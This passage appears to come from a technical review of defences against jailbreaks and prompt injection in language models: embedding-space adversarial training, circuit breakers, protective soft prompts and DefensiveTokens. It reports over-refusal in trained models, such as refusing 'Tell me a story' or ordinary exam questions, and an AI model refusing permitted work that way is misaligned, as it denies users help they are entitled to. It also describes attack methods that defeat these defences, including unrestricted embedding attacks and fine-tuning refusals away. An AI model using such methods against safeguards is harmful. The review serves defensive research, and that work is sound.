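A model could satisfy this objective by refusing everything, and Xhonneux and colleagues tried two ways to prevent that. The first, CAT, adds seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request and trains the model to reproduce the replies in those conversations. The second, CAPO, uses no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version and aims for a fixed gap between the safe and the harmful reply, so training doesn't reward ever stronger refusals.

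Training against embedding attacks reduces the computation needed to find each attack. An earlier method, R2D2, used GCG to find text attacks during training, and testing candidate tokens took 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes per attack. Embedding attacks don't require these tests, so Xhonneux and colleagues used 10 forward and 10 backward passes, a 128.5-fold reduction in the total. They also report that R2D2's whole training run took 299 times as much computation as CAPO's, partly because R2D2 computed 64,000 attacks and CAPO about 23,000.

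### Robustness to text attacks

The training uses perturbed embeddings, but most attackers can only send text. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore tested the trained models with text attacks on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. In the table, PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The harmless requests are 40 everyday tasks, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. Each cell gives the result before and after training.

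| Model and method | GCG success, % | PAIR success, % | Harmless requests answered, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 97.5 → 90 | 8.14 → 7.53 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 100 → 100 | 5.76 → 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 | 6.74 → 5.81 |
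| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 | 6.27 → 6.04 |

GCG became much less successful against every model. PAIR's results were less consistent, perhaps because its rewritten requests can end up far from the original, outside the region that training covered.

The perturbations seem to have made the difference. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same preference training on Gemma without them, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one request. With perturbations computed in a single step, it fell by 62.5 points. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that strong would give with just four models.

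It isn't obvious why practice with vectors that match no text should help against text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result for a much simpler model, a transformer without softmax that learns linear regression from the examples in its input. They derive an upper limit on its error when an attacker alters those examples, and the limit has roughly the form

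A / (σ⁴ + ε⁴) + constant

Here ε is the size of the embedding perturbations in training, σ is the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix (the least it stretches any input), and A depends on the attack and the matrix. Larger perturbations in training therefore lower the limit for attacks on the input itself. But lowering the limit doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the proof uses a simplified training objective. The proof makes the transfer to text plausible but doesn't establish it for language models.

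Fu and Wang also tested CAT on six chat models. On average, GCG's success rate fell from 54% to 14% and PAIR's from 42% to 10%. But the models became much less useful. Their average win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, fell from 83% to 47%, and Mistral's fell from 91% to 16%.

They tried to reduce this loss by keeping the singular values of the embedding matrix close together, as their formula suggests. This raised Vicuna's win rate from 37% with CAT to 65%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But the same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 46% to 30%.

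### Over-refusal

Models trained this way can learn to refuse requests because of their wording instead of their content. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite version of the same request. Data sets of harmful requests consist largely of commands, so the model had evidently learned to associate commands with harm. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands.

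Common tests of knowledge can miss refusals of ordinary questions. They usually leave out the chat template, the markers that format text as a conversation, and a model may refuse only when those markers are present. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 exam questions with the template, the original Zephyr refused none, the R2D2 version refused 308, and the version trained on embeddings refused 217.

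### Tests with several attacks

*MixAT* (2025) uses a stricter measure of robustness, counting a request as broken if the model complies with the plain request or if any of six text attacks succeeds. The same comparison includes latent adversarial training, which *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies to refusal. The training loop is the same, but the perturbation is added to the residual stream at a later layer instead of to the input embeddings.

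These are the results for Zephyr-7B. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a low score here indicates over-refusal. MMLU tests knowledge.

| Training | Requests broken by at least one attack, % | XSTest, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.8 | 56.2 |
| R2D2 (text attacks) | 77.5 | 33.6 | 56.1 |
| CAT (input embeddings) | 70 | 50.8 | 54.8 |
| Latent adversarial training, first version | 97.5 | 93.2 | 55.4 |
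| Latent adversarial training, second version | 52.5 | 38.4 | 22.9 |
| MixAT (paraphrases and embeddings) | 15 | 74.0 | 55.8 |

No single attack broke the CAT model on more than 42.5% of requests, but together the attacks broke it on 70%. The combined figure is the better guide to a model's safety because an attacker can try several methods. Results for latent training depend heavily on the version and the model. A published Llama-3-8B trained this way did considerably better than Zephyr. Attacks broke it on 40% of requests, compared with 90% for the untrained model and 82.5% for CAT.

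MixAT starts from a persuasive paraphrase of the harmful request and then searches for a bounded perturbation around it. This covers both very different wordings and small changes to each. On Zephyr, MixAT did better than training on paraphrases alone, after which attacks still succeeded on 77.5% of requests. But MixAT still makes the model less useful, reducing the XSTest score of Llama-3-8B from 98% to 40%.

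Another successor, WARDEN, leaves the attacks alone and changes how much each one counts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average loss with

τ · log(average of exp(loss / τ))

which gives more weight to the examples that the model handles worst. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and τ is 1, the second counts about 7.4 times as much as the first. If τ is 10, it counts only about 1.2 times as much. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

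With CAPO on Mistral-7B, WARDEN reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44% to 21%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. On Zephyr, it reduced the success rate from 23% to 12%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Embedding training sometimes adds little protection to a model that is already hard to attack. The average success rate was 5% against the original Llama-3-8B and 6.25% against a version that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues trained with CAT, a difference that could easily be chance with 40 requests per test.

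### When training on text works better

In a recent test, embedding training protected a model against prompt injection no better than training on fixed injected texts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads for an honest user. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, inserted ten free vectors into the hidden instructions, optimised the vectors to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obey, and trained the model to ignore the result. Across six variants of this training, injections succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 98.1% before training and 1.8% after training on fixed injected texts alone. Doubling the length of the optimisation made the models more secure, but in one variant it reduced the score on a knowledge test from 45.2% to 25.9%.

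The 1.8% figure seems to come from tests against fixed texts of the same general kind as those used in training. Chen, Peng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks, which keep changing an injection until it works, succeed more than 95% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on fixed texts. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well the embedding-trained models would resist a determined attacker.

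The paper's main defence trains the model on text injections that another language model refined over 240 attempts each, and it also changes the training objective. In AgentDojo, a test of models that use tools such as email, attackers with 800 attempts per task succeeded 8.8% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B trained this way, and 78.8% of the time against the same model trained with Meta-SecAlign. The defence caused no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability. The main advantage of embedding attacks is that they take less computation, but this matters less than it did in 2024, when text attacks took too much computation for this kind of training.

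### Circuit breakers and their re-evaluation

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) introduced circuit breakers, a training method that pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction, so that the model becomes incoherent instead of continuing the text. When Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the start of a harmful reply, its activations with and without circuit breakers diverged sharply from layer 10 on, while the model was still processing the supplied text. In principle, the method should work however the attacker produced the harmful internal state.

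Text attacks had little success against circuit breakers. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) presents a model that writes attack suffixes, and its suffixes got past the defence on 10 of 520 harmful requests.

The original evaluation also reported low success rates for embedding attacks. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the attack had been weak, because in other fields attacks on continuous inputs succeed every time when their size is not limited. They used a different optimisation rule, started the vectors from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of repeated letters, and had the model write 20 replies per request during the optimisation.

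| Embedding attack on circuit breakers | Mistral-7B, % | Llama-3-8B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimisation rule and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, counting any success in 20 replies | 100 | 100 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the original because it doesn't count extra replies. Two changes that needed no extra computation raised the success rate above 50%. Schwinn and Geisler did no further tuning, so those figures may be too low. The last row shows that the defence can't guarantee a refusal. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the test can't show whether the defence made the attack any harder.

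### Attacks without a size limit

The other defences have the same weakness. The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained resisted better than the originals as long as the perturbations stayed within the limit used in training. Without that limit, the attack drove the loss to zero on every model, well below the level at which a model starts to comply.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". To compare defences, the paper therefore limits the attacker to changing only some of the numbers in each token's embedding, such as 112 of 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. This test can rank defences, but an attacker who has the weights faces no such limit in practice.

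Unrestricted attacks don't necessarily move the embeddings far. In the same experiments, successful attacks hardly changed the embeddings' length, and their cosine similarity with the originals stayed very close to 1. If it was 0.99, for example, each vector moved by

√(2 − 2 · 0.99) ≈ 0.14 times its own length

which can still be more than a training limit allows. A developer could raise the limit, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that training with larger perturbations made models less useful.

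### How a soft prompt can protect a model

Many developers put a written safety prompt in front of every request, telling the model not to help with anything harmful. Zheng and colleagues found in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) that such prompts push a model's activations in a direction associated with refusal, even when the request is harmless.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation scores above 5 along this direction. A harmful request scores 4 and an innocent question about kitchen knives scores 3.5. A written prompt that adds 2 to both scores makes the model refuse both. A better prompt would raise the harmful request's score and lower the knife question's.

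Their method, called DRO, searches for such a prompt among free vectors. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes the procedure in more detail:

1. Start from the embeddings of a written safety prompt.
2. Run the frozen model on harmful and harmless requests, with and without the prompt, and record its activations.
3. Keep the four directions in which these activations vary most, which turns a vector of thousands of numbers into one of four.
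4. Adjust the prompt's vectors so that harmful requests move towards refusal and harmless ones move away from it.

Zheng and colleagues report that DRO worked clearly better than written safety prompts across eight models, without reducing general performance. *The Safety Operator* builds on this with a similar two-part objective, but optimises only one instruction in a longer system prompt and keeps the rest fixed. Its objective can produce an instruction made of free vectors, real tokens or readable English.

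Protecting a model with a soft prompt is harder than attacking it with one. A soft prompt that suppresses refusal can push every request in the same direction, while a protective one must make the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The two are otherwise similar. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) trains one of each, starting from a written safety prompt and its opposite. The protective prompt's objective has an extra term that penalises refusing harmless instructions.

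Saglam and Kalogerias make a model's answers safer by optimising the embeddings of each prompt without changing its words. Their method needs no retraining, but it has to repeat the optimisation for every new prompt, whereas a soft prompt can be reused once trained.

### Protective prompts under attack

A protective prompt can also be trained against attacks. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) alternates between improving an attack text placed after the request and improving a defensive prefix placed before it. This is adversarial training that changes a prompt instead of the model's weights. The method, called PAT, is also meant to work on closed models, which accept only text, so its prefixes presumably consist of real tokens.

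PAT gave limited protection when the attacks varied. *MixAT* tested it on Llama-3-8B, along with a similar method called RPO. PAT's published prefix reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 25% to 5%, but 72.5% of requests still succeeded under at least one attack, compared with 90% without a prefix. A retrained prefix did worse, at 82.5%. A prompt meant to protect a model can also make it more vulnerable. With RPO's prefix, every request succeeded under at least one attack, and success rates rose from 82.5% to 100% for human-written jailbreaks and from 47.5% to 60% for GCG.

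DefensiveTokens are free vectors that protect against prompt injection. A model's developer optimises a few of them and publishes them with the model, and application builders can choose whether to put them in front of the input. According to *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), attacks succeeded between a tenth and half as often as with simple defences, such as reminding the model of its task. This made the vectors about as effective as StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune the model.

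That comparison is less reassuring because adaptive attacks have broken Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. DefensiveTokens matched SecAlign on weaker attacks, but that doesn't show whether it would do better or worse against adaptive ones. The vectors are designed to protect honest users from dangerous outside material, not to stop malicious users.

### Who can take the protection away?

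Anyone who can remove a protective soft prompt gets the original model back. Whether this matters depends on who runs the model and who is attacking it.

| Situation | Protective soft prompt | Robustness training |
|---|---|---|
| A provider runs the model and accepts only text | The provider adds it to every request, and users can't remove it | Users can't change the weights and have to attack with text |
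| A provider runs the model and accepts vectors | It stays in place, but a user's vectors can work against it | The user can try embedding attacks |
| An honest person runs a downloaded model on untrusted material | It stays in place because the operator wants it | It helps against attacks in the material |
| An attacker runs a downloaded model | The attacker leaves it out | The attacker can use unlimited embedding attacks or fine-tune the weights |

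A protective prompt for an open-weight model can be worth publishing even though anyone can omit it (third row), because the people who run the model are often the ones who need protecting. For example, a company that uses a downloaded model to read its email has no reason to leave out a defence against malicious messages, unless the defence makes the model noticeably worse.

In the last row, a protective prompt is useless. Robustness training is built into the weights, so an attacker has to act to remove it. But *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) concludes that tampering can easily undo even defences designed to resist it, and the *TamperBench* results are consistent with this.

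### Is robustness training worthwhile for open-weight models?

The best argument for training on embeddings is that many people use open-weight models through someone else's server, where they can only send text. The training made text attacks less successful on most of the models tested, and every host that serves the trained model gets this benefit without extra work. It may also stop people who would misuse a model if doing so took no effort but won't learn how to attack one.

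The argument against such training is that it only makes an attack harder, possibly by very little. Schwinn and colleagues fitted their soft prompts in little more than a second per request, so even if a defence made this a hundred times slower, an attack would still take only about two minutes. Only one person has to do the work, too, since anyone who fine-tunes the refusals away can publish the resulting model for others to download. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss, doesn't have this particular weakness, because an attack on refusal can't bring out what the model never learned.

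Both arguments are sound, but they concern different attackers. Robustness training is worthwhile for models that companies will host, if it doesn't make them much less useful. It shouldn't count for much in deciding whether a model with dangerous knowledge is safe to release.

The loss of usefulness also reduces the protection that the training gives in practice. It affects honest users, but an attacker with the weights can avoid it. Hosts can usually choose among many versions of an open-weight model, and few would choose one whose answers had become as poor as those of the Mistral model that Fu and Wang trained with CAT.
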